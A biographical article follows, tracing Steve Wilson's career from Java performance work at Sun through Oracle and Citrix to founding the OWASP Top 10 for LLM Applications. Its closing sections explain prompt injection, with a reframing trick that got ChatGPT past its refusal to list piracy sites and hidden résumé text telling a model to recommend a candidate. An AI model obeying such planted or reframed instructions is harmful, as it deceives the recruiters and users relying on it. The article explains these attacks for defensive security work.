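# Steve Wilson: From Java Engineer at Sun Microsystems to AI Security Leader

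## Java performance work at Sun Microsystems, 1997 to 2000

Steve Wilson is an American software executive who founded the OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications, a widely used list of security risks. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community that publishes free security guidance. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, that learns from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. Wilson spent most of his working life building infrastructure software. In 2023, he said in the *OWASP Top Ten for LLMs* episode of The Application Security Podcast that he had never worked in security before the job he then held. In the first well-documented part of his career, he worked on making Java run faster.

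Sun Microsystems, a Silicon Valley maker of workstations and servers, introduced Java in 1995. A C compiler translates code into instructions for one kind of processor, whereas a Java compiler produces bytecode, an intermediate form that a program called the Java virtual machine (JVM) runs. Any computer with a JVM can run the same bytecode, whatever its processor or operating system. The web made this attractive because a page could include an applet, a small Java program that the browser downloaded and ran on the reader's machine.

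Portability made Java programs slower. The first JVMs interpreted bytecode, working out what each instruction meant every time it ran. O'Reilly's *Introduction* to tuning Java programs attributes the overhead partly to this extra layer between program and hardware and partly to Java's dynamic nature, which leaves some work until the program is running. Managing memory added to the overhead. Java programs create many objects, small bundles of data and code, and the JVM has to find and clear away the ones no longer in use, a job known as garbage collection. *The Java Language Environment*, an early white paper now on Oracle's site, gives a rate of roughly 119,000 new objects a second on the high-end machines of the day, or about eight microseconds each.

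Engineers tried to speed up Java with just-in-time compilers, which turn bytecode into native machine instructions while the program runs, but complaints about slowness continued. When Wilson wrote *Java Platform Performance* (2000) with his colleague Jeff Kesselman, a search of one Usenet discussion group turned up nearly 3,000 articles containing both "Java" and "slow". The count is crude, since an article defending Java's speed would match too, but it gives a fair idea of how widespread the complaint was. Wilson's explanation was that programmers' ambitions had grown as fast as the technology. Companies that had first known Java as a way to animate web pages were now writing large business systems in it.

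### Before Sun

In interviews since 2023, Wilson has begun his career story before Sun, with an AI company he says he founded in 1992 on leaving college. He gives the fullest account in Curiouser & Curiouser's *Securing Agentic AI*. He and his partners tried to build neural networks, programs that learn from examples, on a Macintosh II with eight megabytes of memory. The business kept them fed for a few years. Then the web arrived, and they decided AI was not ready and closed the company. Wilson says he took a job at Sun to learn how the web worked. On AI or Not's *Steve Wilson and Pamela Isom*, he added that his partners were a few friends and that they sold some of what they built. On What's the BUZZ?'s *Secure Your LLM Against Common Vulnerabilities*, he said the venture came 30 years too early. Mukherjee, writing up another podcast, says Wilson set AI aside when the internet took off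 in 1995.

These accounts are broadly consistent, but they all come from Wilson himself, three decades later, and he doesn't name the company, a product or a customer in any of them. InformIT's *Steve Wilson*, a biography from his Sun years, doesn't mention an AI company. It describes "several years as an independent consultant specializing in object-oriented technologies", which build software out of objects. Both may be true, since he could have consulted between the end of the company and 1997, or the company could have earned part of its income from consulting. A failed AI venture would also have had little relevance to an author biography for a Java book. For now, Wilson's word is the only evidence that the company existed or made any money.

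### A week with a profiler

The record is much more reliable from 1997 on, because Wilson wrote it down within about three years. Sun hired him that year as a contractor to work on Swing, a toolkit for building the windows, buttons and menus of Java programs. Java already had such a toolkit, the Abstract Window Toolkit, but Wilson thought it primitive and "hobbled" by a lowest-common-denominator design. Sun's engineers gave Swing a much richer set of components and the ability to change the look of a whole program at once. They wrote it entirely in Java, so every menu and scroll bar depended on the speed of Java itself.

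Sun released Swing in mid-1998. Thousands of developers adopted it, and some complained. The complaints about speed troubled Wilson most, and he persuaded his manager to give him a week to investigate them. He downloaded a trial copy of a profiling package and began examining different parts of the toolkit. Profiling means measuring a running program to find where it uses time or memory. A typical profiler lists the program's methods (named blocks of code) in order of the time each one takes, and it can trace which other methods repeatedly call the most time-consuming ones.

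Wilson found several fairly easy improvements that week and sent a report to the Swing team. Other engineers began their own analyses, and over the next few months he spent more and more of his time on tuning. In late 1998 the team shipped a version that he describes as more than twice as fast on typical tasks. The figure is the team's own, and the preface does not list the tasks. Later in the book, he and Kesselman explain that much of the gain came from stopping Swing from creating large numbers of objects it did not need. The engineers found where this happened by profiling memory use, and removing the waste made many common operations in Swing 1.1 about 100 percent faster.

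JTable, the component that displays tables of data, roughly doubled in speed in many cases after the first round of work, but some users still found it too slow. By then, no single method stood out in the profile. The team eventually looked at cumulative time, which counts the time a method takes plus the time of everything it calls. They found that JViewport, the component that handles scrolling, used almost no time itself but made the table redraw a great deal. A redesign made scrolling up to three times faster, and the improvement shipped in version 1.3 of Java's standard edition.

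Complaints continued after the late-1998 release, which persuaded Wilson that the problem was more complicated than he had thought. Around the end of that year, he joined the performance team in Sun's Java Software unit to work on performance full time. He spent a lot of his time with outside developers who were building serious systems. His group pushed for changes to the libraries or the JVM where those would help, but often the problem was in the developers' own code. By the time the book came out, he was managing the team.

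### What the book taught

*Java Platform Performance* grew out of those conversations. Wilson's co-author, Kesselman, was an engineer on the same team and had earlier developed computer games, according to the book's back cover. The first half of the book covers how to organize tuning work, and the second half covers specific techniques.

It opens by dividing "performance" into five things that people often confuse. The first and most familiar is computational performance, or how much work the processor does to get a result. The choice of algorithm affects this most. The second is memory use, or RAM footprint. A program that needs more memory than the machine has must use the disk, which is far slower, and programmers often miss this because their own machines are better equipped than their customers'. The third is startup time. If a page with an applet takes 90 seconds to load, most visitors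 will leave. The fourth is scalability, or how well a program handles greater load, such as whether a server that copes with 50 users also copes with 1,000. The fifth is perceived performance, or how fast the program feels. A programmer can improve this without speeding up any code, for instance by moving a slow task into the background so that the buttons still respond.

The separation matters in practice because fixing one problem can leave another unchanged or make it worse. For example, holding a whole file in memory speeds up copying it but increases the memory footprint.

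In the chapter "Measurement Is Everything", Wilson and Kesselman wanted teams to agree on performance targets before writing code, such as an average response within two seconds for 100 simultaneous users, and then to run benchmarks (repeatable timed tests) throughout development. They recommended a stopwatch for some jobs. They warned against trusting very small tests because early versions of HotSpot, Sun's advanced JVM, could not compile a method the first time a program ran it. A short test therefore often ran entirely in slow interpreted mode and made good code look bad.

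A made-up example shows why they put measuring before tuning. Suppose a program takes 10 seconds to open a document. It spends 8 seconds working out font sizes, half a second sorting a list and 1.5 seconds on everything else. A programmer who suspects the sort rewrites it and makes it ten times faster. The sort now takes 0.05 seconds, and the document opens in 9.55 seconds, a difference no user will notice. Even an instantaneous sort would leave 9.5 seconds. Halving the font work instead would bring the total down to 6 seconds.

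The font example comes from a case in the book, where profiling showed that a program was constantly looking up font measurements because its menu items kept recalculating their preferred size. Wilson and Kesselman preferred to store the size and recalculate it only when the text or font changed, rather than speed up the lookup. They thought programmers were too quick to make a slow method faster when they could call it less often.

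The techniques in the second half follow the same line. One chapter is about avoiding small temporary objects, the problem that had slowed Swing. Another deals with class loading. A Java program consists of classes, units of code that the JVM loads as it needs them, and a program that loads a great many will start slowly and take up more memory, so the chapter shows ways of getting by with fewer. The most dramatic numbers come from something simpler, copying a 370-kilobyte picture on the authors' test machine:

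| How the program copies the file | Time |
|---|---|
| One byte at a time | 10,800 milliseconds |
| Through Java's standard buffers, which batch the reads and writes | 130 milliseconds |
| In one piece, through a buffer the size of the file | 33 milliseconds |
| In blocks, through one buffer kept for reuse | 22 milliseconds |

The version in the second row runs about 83 times faster than the one in the first, and only a few lines of code differ. These figures hold only for the machine and software that produced them, but the lesson that disks handle large blocks far better than single bytes did not depend on the test machine.

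Hans Muller, the technical lead of the Swing project, provided the material for the book's chapter 11, on keeping user interfaces responsive. Wilson and Kesselman thanked him for the nights and weekends he put into it.

John Zukowski compared six books on Java performance soon afterwards. He rated this one good on the tuning process, object loading and user interfaces, a topic on which four of the others had nothing. He rated it poor on threads, which let a program do several things at once, and found nothing in it on distributed computing. Those were serious gaps for anyone building the large server systems discussed in the introduction. The strengths and weaknesses are much what one would expect from an author whose background was in Swing.

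### Looking back from 2011

Wilson wrote about these years in a foreword to *Java Performance* by Hunt and John (2011), a much longer book on the same subject. "Java was slow," he wrote, and this limited where people could use it. He recalled two approaches to the problem. One was to make the platform faster, through better compilation, garbage collection and lock handling in the JVM, and through more efficient libraries. The other was to teach people to write fast Java, since the language looked like C but required quite different habits. His own book was part of the second effort, and he called it one of the first on Java performance. Zukowski's dates support this, since only one of the six books, from August 1999, is older.

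According to Wilson, the two efforts together turned Java into a language for the largest business systems. That is plausible, but the "we" in the foreword includes many more people than his team, and faster hardware also helped. He and Kesselman noted in 2000 that the average PC was ten times as fast as when Java first appeared. Neither book separates the team's contribution from these other factors.

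Wilson's foreword also describes the tools the team had lacked. Early profilers slowed a program so badly that nobody could leave them running on a live system. By 2011 the JVM had built-in monitoring tools with almost no overhead, so engineers could watch a program while it did its real work. James Gosling, who created Java, also wrote a foreword to Hunt and John's book. He argued for measurement more bluntly than Wilson, writing that the hardest part is nearly always finding the trouble and that even experienced people guess wrong.

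### How early was "early"?

Wilson often introduces himself as an early member of the Java team, as he did on The Application Security Podcast. The dates support a modest reading of that claim, since he arrived in 1997, when the platform was, as he put it in the 2011 foreword, "young and just gaining popularity". He joined Sun's Java organization as a contractor to work on a toolkit that became one of the platform's standard libraries, and then worked on the speed of the platform itself. On AI or Not, however, the description became a member of the team that developed the Java programming language, which a listener would take to mean the people who created it. Wilson was not one of them, as the language had already been in public use for two years when he arrived.

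He signed the 2011 foreword as a "founding member" of the Java performance team. That claim is harder to judge because he wrote in 2000 that he "joined" the team in late 1998, which suggests it already existed, though he may have joined as it was being formed.

Wilson told Frontier Enterprise, in *Exabeam Chief AI Officer sees agentic AI changing SOCs*, that he gave security little thought for the first ten years of his career. If he counts from 1992, those years include all of his performance work at Sun. He recalled that software shipped on floppy disks, and that security meant perhaps running a virus scan on the disk before it went to the factory.

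Java's designers had to think harder about security because an applet was a stranger's program running on the user's computer. Wilson says they distinguished trusted from untrusted code from the beginning and built security management into the applet. The JVM could run a trusted program without restrictions while denying an unknown applet access to, say, the user's files. Wilson calls this groundbreaking for its time, but it did not hold up as the web grew more complex. Having a virtual machine on every laptop gave attackers too many targets, and he remembers years of debate about how to get rid of Java and Flash, another technology for running programs in web pages. He is recalling work done near him and does not claim any part in the applet security design, though he drew on the history of web security two decades later when he looked for a way to approach AI. *Java Platform Performance*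 has twelve chapters and two appendices, none of them on security, and the problem it describes with applets is that they take too long to load.

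## Data center and cloud software at Sun, Oracle and Citrix, 2000 to 2020

When his Java book came out in 2000, Wilson was an engineering manager running a performance team. By October 2007 he was a Sun vice president in charge of systems management, the tools for installing, updating and monitoring many servers from one place. The years between 2000 and 2007 are the least documented of his career.

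### The gap after 2000

The Org, an online career directory, and Zonebourse, a French financial site, both list Cassatt Corporation among Wilson's former employers without giving dates. Zonebourse puts him in sales and marketing there. Redmond Magazine's *Cassatt to Ship Major Collage Update* (2004) reported that William Coleman, the former chief executive of BEA Systems, had founded the San Jose start-up about 15 months before December 2004, so Wilson can't have worked there before the second half of 2003. Its main product, Collage, managed large groups of cheap Linux and Windows servers, which was similar to Wilson's work at Sun a few years later. Taft's *Sun, Gingell Part Company* (2004) reported that Sun's chief engineer, Rob Gingell, was also leaving for Cassatt, after 20 years at Sun, to join former colleagues.

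Network World's contributor page credits Wilson with "nearly a decade" at Sun, which also fits with a break from the company. He arrived in 1997 and was still a vice president there in May 2009, about 12 years later. A gap of two or three years would reconcile the figures, and there is room for one between late 2003 and October 2007. But biographies are often imprecise about lengths of service, and the directories aren't much more reliable. Zonebourse lists Wilson as leaving Sun in 2011, a year after Oracle absorbed the company. His dates at Cassatt, his exact job there, the date of his return to Sun and the date he first became a vice president all remain unknown.

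Zonebourse also lists him as a principal of Emergent Behavior LLC but gives no dates or description. The name would fit the AI company he says he founded in 1992 or the consulting work InformIT mentions, but the listing doesn't connect it to either.

### Sun's answer to VMware

Server virtualization lets one physical machine do the work of several. A program called a hypervisor divides the hardware among virtual machines, each running its own operating system. A company can then move ten lightly used servers onto one physical machine, but it still has to patch and monitor all ten systems, as well as the machine that hosts them.

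VMware dominated the virtualization market when Wilson presented Sun's plans on a conference call on October 5, 2007. Sun "has virtualization in its DNA", he said in Network Computing's *Sun Sets Out Virtualization Plans* (2007), but he admitted that the company had not always got the message across. The new product family, xVM, had two main parts. xVM Server was a hypervisor for machines with Intel and AMD chips. Sun built it around Xen, an open-source hypervisor, and intended it to run Windows, Linux and Sun's Solaris operating system. Ops Center was the management console, which Wilson said would handle thousands of physical and virtual servers.

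Sun built Ops Center partly from its N1 management tools and Sun Connection, which came from a company it had bought, according to RedMonk's *Sun xVM Ops Center* (2007). RedMonk, an analyst firm whose clients included Sun, liked the plan but thought Sun had a lot of catching up to do. Most people assumed that Sun's management tools worked only with Sun's machines, and Ops Center didn't yet cover Windows.

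Sun's chief executive, Jonathan Schwartz, publicly launched xVM that November at OpenWorld, Oracle's annual conference. Wilson demonstrated Ops Center on stage and explained its simple interface by telling the crowd, "Not everyone is a hardcore UNIX admin." Sun said it would put $2 billion behind xVM, according to ABC News' *Sun Enters Virtualization Fray*. The venue looks odd because Oracle had announced its own Xen-based hypervisor only days earlier.

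Some Sun customers had doubts about xVM. One of them, in Network Computing's *Sun Launches Virtual Assault*, wanted Sun to spend its research money on Zones, a Solaris feature that already isolated applications from one another on a single machine. An unnamed analyst called xVM a "marketing check-box" that let Sun appear to belong in VMware's market.

### What Ops Center did, and how Sun hoped to make money

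Ops Center reached general release in February 2008, ahead of the second-quarter date Wilson had given. Sun Microsystems' *Sun Announces Availability of Sun xVM Ops Center* (2008) describes how the software scanned the network to find servers, including ones that were switched off. It could remotely install an operating system on a blank machine and update the firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware. It also patched Solaris and two commercial versions of Linux, and could simulate a patch first to show what would change. It then monitored the machines and reported which ones were up to date.

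Sun released the source code under version 3 of the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone use and change a program as long as they pass on the same rights with any version they distribute. Sun planned to make money from support subscriptions, which cost $100 to $350 per managed server per year. An optional package with on-site installation and training cost another $10,000.

Wilson, by then vice president of xVM, made the case for this approach in an interview with Galli (2008), in *Sun Not So Quiet on the Virtualization Front*. He argued that other vendors offered open-source hypervisors but most kept their management tools proprietary, which made it hard for customers who depended on those tools to leave. Sun would make both open source. xVM Server would also run virtual machines made for VMware's or Microsoft's hypervisors, so customers could try it without converting them. This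 was a sensible pitch for a latecomer, though the same openness would also make it easy for customers to return to their previous vendor.

Wilson rejected the idea that Sun was late. He told Galli that the market was "wide open" because fewer than 10 percent of servers with Intel-type chips ran a hypervisor. But VMware and Microsoft were already winning most new orders, with 44 percent and 23 percent respectively in the second quarter of 2008, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Galvin later reprinted in a column for system administrators. Sun also resold VMware's software on its own servers, an arrangement Wilson called "coopetition".

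He had hopes for a third product, VirtualBox, which runs extra operating systems on a desktop computer. Sun was buying its German maker, Innotek. He reasoned that developers would use VirtualBox on their own machines and then steer their colleagues in the data center toward xVM Server.

### A hypervisor that hardly arrived

Sun had promised xVM Server for the second quarter of 2008 but launched it on September 10. Waters (2008), in *Sun Expands Virtualization Portfolio, Partners with Microsoft*, described version 1.0 as Sun's first hypervisor for data centers. Wilson demonstrated it on several browsers and operating systems. Waters also reported his claim that one customer had virtualized 50,000 server cores "with the product", which is hard to believe of a version 1.0 on its launch day. Network Computing's *Sun Shifts Virtual Target* (2008) gives a more believable version, in which he mentioned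 the 50,000 cores while describing how many things administrators now had to manage, and did not claim that they ran on xVM Server.

The same article said the hypervisor was available, with paid licenses from $500 per physical server per year. Six months later, people who followed Sun closely couldn't find it. In March, Ward (2009), in *Here Comes the Sun?*, was shocked to discover that Sun had shipped two generations of management software and still had "no base hypervisor". In April, Galvin (2009) compared five ways of virtualizing a Sun system in *Pete's All Things Sun* and warned that xVM Server "has not yet shipped", so its features might not work as expected. Sun may have given some customers early copies, but the product can't have had many users if a specialist columnist thought it was unreleased.

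In early May 2009 Sun stopped developing xVM Server as a separate product and moved its engineers to Ops Center. Wilson said commercial Solaris would not include the hypervisor either. By July, SOLORI's *Quick Take* (2009), a post on a virtualization blog, counted xVM among the products that had left the market, along with Virtual Iron, a small competitor that Oracle had bought and shut down. It advised customers to be wary of virtualization suites from smaller players, because an acquirer could discontinue them.

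Oracle had agreed to buy Sun that April, and it had little use for a second Xen-based hypervisor. That may explain the timing of the decision, but xVM Server was already most of a year behind schedule before the deal. The Xen code remained for a while in OpenSolaris, the open-source edition of Sun's operating system, but Galvin wrote in October 2009 that many sites wanted "mainstream and well-tested solutions" and would choose between VMware and Microsoft.

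The other two products did much better. VirtualBox lost the xVM name in late 2009 and passed to Oracle, which was still releasing new versions in October 2026. Ops Center also passed to Oracle, and Wilson moved there with it.

### Ops Center at Oracle

Oracle completed its purchase of Sun in January 2010. That November, Wilson, as Oracle's vice president of systems management, presented Oracle Enterprise Manager 11g Ops Center. Enterprise Manager was Oracle's existing suite for managing databases and business applications, while Ops Center managed the servers and operating systems beneath them. DBTA's *Oracle Unveils Oracle Enterprise Manager 11g Ops Center* quotes Wilson on the release's two aims, to cover more kinds of equipment and to join the two sets of tools.

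Needle reported for InternetNews.com that 11g managed physical and virtual servers with Sun's SPARC or Intel-type chips, their firmware, Solaris and Oracle Linux, clusters, Sun storage and Oracle's network equipment. 11g also managed Exadata and Exalogic, large machines that Oracle sold as complete packages of hardware and software.

Wilson gave Needle the example of a database that slows down because a fan or power supply has failed in a server that belongs to another department. Without the joined tools, the database administrator looks for a fault in the database. With them, the administrator can see the hardware fault and call the right person. Someone about to shut down a server for maintenance can also click on it and see which applications are running there.

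In 2008, Wilson's team had promoted Ops Center as open-source software that could manage machines from HP, IBM and Dell. Two years later, Oracle promoted it as the way to run Oracle equipment from the application down to the disk. SOLORI had predicted in 2009 that Oracle would favor tools built for its own products over general-purpose ones.

Wilson later became vice president of engineering in the division that developed the whole Enterprise Manager suite. Network World's page lists this as his last post before Citrix but gives no date.

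### From installed software to subscriptions at Citrix

Citrix sells software that lets employees open their work applications and desktops from whatever computer or phone they have. Wilson joined the company between November 2010, when he was speaking for Oracle, and April 2019, when Citrix (2019) profiled him on its blog as vice president of products for cloud. None of his biographies gives the exact year.

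The order of his titles at Citrix is also uncertain. Network World lists him as vice president of product for cloud and the Internet of Things. TechTarget's biography lists his area as "Workspace ecosystem and analytics". Workspace is the Citrix product that gathers an employee's applications in one place. The *Thought Leadership Bio* from ASAP, an association for people who manage business partnerships, describes him as vice president of products for cloud and core services, responsible for parts of Workspace and Citrix Analytics and for product design across the company. An SC World biography written after he left lists him as vice president of product management for Citrix Cloud. These could be successive jobs or different descriptions of overlapping ones. He was a vice president throughout, and all of these roles concern deciding what to build, whereas his last post at Oracle was in engineering.

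According to his SC World biography, Wilson led Citrix's products from "traditional on-prem to SaaS". On-premises software runs on the customer's own servers, and the customer typically buys a license, installs the program and decides when to upgrade. With software as a service (SaaS), the vendor runs the program on its own or rented servers, and customers pay a subscription to use it over the internet. The vendor then has to keep the service running and apply every patch itself, work that Ops Center had been designed to help customers do in their own data centers. The vendor also receives its income gradually, and customers can stop paying if they lose interest.

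In the 2019 profile, Wilson talked mostly about the variety of devices that companies now had to support. People used phones and tablets as well as laptops, and were starting to bring Amazon's Alexa and Apple TV into the office. He wanted to know how a company could let all of these in securely. The profile also describes a plan to use AI to spare workers from switching between applications, which it says can lower a person's "behavioral IQ" by 20 points. It attributes the number to studies of software developers but names none of them.

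The article mentions Wilson's first job at Apple and a start-up he joined after graduating. It appeared four years before he began telling interviewers that he had founded an AI company in 1992, which makes the start-up's existence a little more credible. However, the article describes him as joining the start-up, not founding it, and doesn't connect it with AI. It then skips Sun and Oracle and goes to Citrix.

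### Learning what normal looks like

The Citrix product closest to Wilson's later work was Citrix Analytics. According to Citrix (2018), the company introduced it at its 2017 conference, and it was almost ready for wide release in May 2018. Its first use was user behavior analytics, which looks for security threats in how people use their accounts.

Citrix had an advantage here because employees already used its products to reach their files, applications and networks. Citrix (2018) said in a June post that those products could collect the data themselves, so customers didn't have to install separate monitoring programs. The software used the data to build a profile of each user, then checked for behavior that didn't fit it. A Citrix executive told BizTech (2018) that each person needed a separate profile because no two people in an organization behave the same way.

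Suppose an accountant normally opens 30 files a day from one laptop, and one night her account downloads 4,000 files to an unfamiliar device. A fixed rule might miss this, since the password was correct and she is allowed to read every file. A model of her usual behavior would flag it, and because the traffic passes through Citrix's products, the same system could block the download. Innocent downloads are harder to handle, such as when an accountant needs 4,000 files for an audit.

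The 2018 posts refer to "machine learning" and "advanced algorithms", but machine learning includes many methods simpler than neural networks, the technique Wilson says he tried on a Macintosh in 1992, and the posts don't specify which kind Citrix used. Two biographies list analytics among Wilson's responsibilities, but neither is dated, so they don't show whether he ran the product while Citrix was building it or took it over later.

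### Two separate billions, and 11 patents

Wilson's biographies contain two easily confused figures of about $1 billion. The first is from his time at Oracle, where he led development of a software product line with $1 billion in annual sales, according to ASAP's biography. SC World's biography identifies the product line as systems management software.

The second number concerns Citrix and appears in later biographies. Exabeam, the security company that hired him in 2023, credited him with moving products to subscriptions "including at Citrix, accounting for over $1 billion in ARR". ARR is annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions. It is unclear whether the billion is for Citrix alone or for all the products he helped to move. OWASP's biography repeats the sentence almost word for word, so it adds no independent support. None of these biographies cites company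 accounts for either number, and even if both are right, they measure the size of businesses in which many other people worked.

According to a speaker biography for an AIMed conference, Wilson holds 11 U.S. and international patents. The biography gives no patent numbers, titles or dates, and his name is too common for a search by name alone to identify them reliably. The 11 patents may cover fewer than 11 inventions, since a company needs a separate patent in each country where it wants protection. Until someone matches the patents to official records, the count rests on the biography, and it is unclear which of his employers they came from.

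## Contrast Security and the start of the OWASP list for language models, 2020 to 2023

Wilson came to security after security problems stalled his product plan. On The Application Security Podcast in June 2023, he said that in his previous job he was head of product at a large software company that had spent years building a new set of cloud services. The services were just starting to catch on when the vice president of engineering told him he needed to cancel the roadmap, the schedule of planned features. After two embarrassing security failures within about a year, the company had given its security team more money. The team bought new scanning tools, ran them on the cloud services' source code and filed a thousand repair requests in a single day.

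The engineering chief had already roughly estimated that just sorting through the tickets would take about 90 days. He allowed 10 hours for each of a thousand issues, then divided the total of 10,000 hours by the number of engineers. Wilson didn't give that number, but the estimate implies roughly 14 to 20 engineers doing nothing else, depending on whether the 90 days include weekends.

Wilson assumed that everyone on the security team "must be an idiot". The tickets delayed the roadmap by about a quarter, and almost none described a real problem. He concedes that the company's security practices were out of date, but says the exercise improved nothing. The only account is Wilson's, and as the head of product who had lost a quarter's work, he had reason to remember the episode unfavorably.

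Wilson doesn't name the company. The dates suggest it was Citrix, because Contrast Security hired him from there in 2020 and he had worked on Citrix's cloud products. He also said on the podcast that his team in that job had built neural networks into its software for user behavior analytics, which fits Citrix Analytics. If the company was Citrix, then Citrix Analytics used neural networks; Citrix's posts from 2018 didn't specify the kind of machine learning.

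### Watching a program from the inside

Contrast sells tools for application security, the practice of finding, fixing and preventing security flaws in software. When Wilson first came across the company, he knew little about the field. He was excited by a way of testing that promised fewer false alarms.

A source-code scanner reads a program without running it and flags code that looks dangerous. For example, a website might look up customers in a database using SQL, the standard language for database queries. In an SQL injection attack, someone types SQL into the username box, and a vulnerable program passes it to the database as a command, perhaps one that returns every customer's Social Security number. A scanner may flag the line that builds the query even if code elsewhere has already made the username safe, so an engineer has to read the code to check whether the flaw is real.

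Contrast instead puts monitoring software inside the application to watch it run. The monitor can follow a username from the web page to the database and check whether any code cleans it on the way. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, agrees in *Improve security testing accuracy using interactive application security testing* that monitoring from inside reduces false alarms. But it lists the method as optional, since many organizations get enough coverage by scanning source code and probing the running program from outside. It also advises turning the monitors off or making them passive on live systems, which they could slow down. A monitor can check only the code that runs during a test.

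The idea was close to the profiling Wilson had done on Java programs at Sun.

Contrast Security (2020) announced Wilson's appointment as chief product officer on December 14, 2020, along with four other executives. He was the first to hold the job, and by 2023 he ran engineering, product management, product marketing and product design for all of the company's products. In the announcement, the company attributed the billion dollars in annual recurring revenue to Citrix's cloud services alone, which is clearer than his later biographies, though it is still an employer's description of a new hire.

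### Jeff Williams and the original Top 10

At Contrast, Wilson worked with Jeff Williams, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, who had helped to found OWASP two decades earlier. On his user page on OWASP's old wiki, *User:Jeff Williams*, Williams recalls meeting with government agencies that knew application security was a problem but were working through the SANS Top 20 instead. He wished for a top ten for application security, and a small team at his consulting firm, Aspect Security, took the lead in writing one.

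Wilson's later book dates that first list to 2001, which is too early. Williams sent the press release to a mailing list on the night of January 12, 2003, for publication the next morning (Williams, 2003, *OWASP Identifies Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities*). He also gives the year as 2003 in Contrast Security's *The OWASP Top Ten and Beyond*. He and his colleagues started Aspect in April 2002, so the team that drafted the list didn't exist in 2001. Williams first heard of OWASP in 2001, which may explain the error.

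Wilson thought the list had changed how people built websites. Early web developers didn't worry about SQL injection because hardly any of them had heard of it. Once there was an agreed list of common flaws, companies could train developers to avoid them and toolmakers could automate the search for them. In 2023 he thought software built on language models was at the same stage as the web before the list. He said securing it was still "a research problem, not a product development problem".

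### A draft by ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the following spring Wilson began to research the security of large language models (LLMs). He gives the fullest account in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his O'Reilly book. He found plenty of research on AI security in general but little organized work on LLMs. He collected the papers and blog posts he could find and used ChatGPT to summarize them. Then he gave ChatGPT a few entries from OWASP's then-current Top 10 for web applications and asked it to draft a list for LLMs in the same format.

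Wilson sent the list to Williams to find out whether it looked new and worth pursuing, without telling him that ChatGPT had written most of it. Williams said it was better than most people's first attempt at a top 10 and encouraged him to propose an OWASP project. When Wilson told this story on the podcast in June 2023, he said he had written the list "just for fun" and felt embarrassed about sending it, but he didn't mention ChatGPT's part. The project's OWASP repository credits the first version to Wilson alone.

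Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future* reports that he worked alone on this version, numbered 0.1, over one weekend. The book describes a longer process of collecting and summarizing. The two accounts are consistent if the weekend covers only the drafting, which would have been quick with ChatGPT producing the text.

ReversingLabs, a software security company, published the draft's ten entries. Prompt injection came first, and the list also included data leakage, overreliance and training data poisoning. Others, such as improper error handling and insufficient access controls, would have suited a list for ordinary websites equally well, perhaps because ChatGPT had web entries to imitate. The people who took over the draft kept and improved about half of it. Only four of its ten risks reached the final list under the same or a similar name. Excessive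 agency, which became one of Wilson's favorites, was not in the draft.

### Eight weeks to a first version

In a May 23 announcement (OWASP, 2023), Wilson wrote that the board had just approved the project, and he invited anyone interested to a call on May 31. He had expected to find 10 or 15 people in the world who cared about the subject. About 170 joined the call, and 260 had signed up by early June.

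The group gave itself eight weeks to produce a first version. Wilson argued that companies were rushing language models into their products with no guidance on how to do so safely, and that anything the group took a year to write would be out of date by the time it was published. The technology did change while the group was working, when OpenAI officially launched plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT use outside services such as travel sites. People soon found ways to exploit them, and the group added insecure plugins to the list.

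According to OWASP, members wrote up 43 possible threats (Infosecurity Magazine reports more than 45) and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. Smaller teams then worked on each entry. Version 0.5 came out on July 1. Version 0.9 merged two entries from that draft and added model theft, which gave the list its final ten. Version 1.0 followed on August 1, nearly nine weeks after the call.

Published figures for the group's size vary, mostly because it kept growing. It had over 370 members at version 0.5, over 440 at version 0.9 and nearly 500 by August. Counts of active contributors rose from more than 100 to more than 125, or more than 130 in Security Affairs' *OWASP Top 10 for LLM*. Infosecurity Magazine's lower August figures, over 400 members and over 100 contributors, look like older or more cautious counts. The larger totals are a poor guide to who did the work. Wilson told Security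 Boulevard in *Understanding the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* (2023) that the group had just under 500 people on its main Slack channel, and joining a channel takes little effort. OWASP's version 0.5 document (2023) names about 60 people, including Williams.

Wilson's employer and its competitors stood to benefit from the list. Companies that sell application security tools advertise that they help with the OWASP Top 10, and before 2023 they had no equivalent list for AI. Wilson acknowledged on the podcast that Contrast was "absolutely" looking at the area, but said that nobody could write the tools without knowing which flaws to look for.

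These are the ten risks in version 1.0, in order of importance:

| Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's |
| Insecure output handling | Another program acts on the model's output without checking it |
| Training data poisoning | Someone tampers with the data from which the model learns |
| Model denial of service | Costly requests slow the model down or run up its owner's bill |
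| Supply chain vulnerabilities | A model, dataset or component from outside is faulty or malicious |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The model reveals confidential data |
| Insecure plugin design | A plugin accepts dangerous requests or lacks proper access controls |
| Excessive agency | The model has more power to act than its task needs or its reliability justifies |
| Overreliance | People or programs trust false or unsuitable output |
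| Model theft | Someone copies the model, or questions it enough to build an imitation |

### Why prompt injection resembles phishing

Wilson's usual example of prompt injection came from a friend who asked ChatGPT for the top 10 websites for pirated software. ChatGPT refused, because OpenAI had set it up not to help with illegal activity. The friend then agreed that such sites sounded dangerous and asked which ones to avoid, and ChatGPT listed them.

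That was a direct injection, in which the user types the malicious instructions. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides them in something the model will read later. A job applicant could add a line to a résumé, in tiny white letters, telling the model to recommend hiring them. A recruiter who asked the model for a summary would see the recommendation but not the hidden line. Indirect attacks are more worrying for ordinary users, who can fall victim just by asking for a summary of a web page that contains hidden instructions.

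SQL injection is similar, since the attacker's data ends up as a command. But a program can find and neutralize SQL by its syntax, or pass the customer's text to the database separately from the query. An instruction in English has no special syntax to distinguish it from other English text. OWASP's version 0.9 document (2023) explains that an LLM does not separate instructions from outside data, so no defense within the model was fully reliable.

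Wilson concluded that prompt injection had much in common with phishing, which uses deceptive messages to trick people into giving something away. Companies had trained their employees to spot phishing for 20 years. The training helped, but people still fell for phishing, and he expected training a model to have similar limits. He had hoped that someone in the group would have a solution, but even members who had worked on AI security at big companies for five years had no easy one.

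He suggested a set of partial defenses instead. A developer could limit the length of prompts and answers, and how often someone can try. He thought the most promising defense was a second model that only screens incoming text. It would have no access to the company's data, so an attacker would gain less by fooling it.

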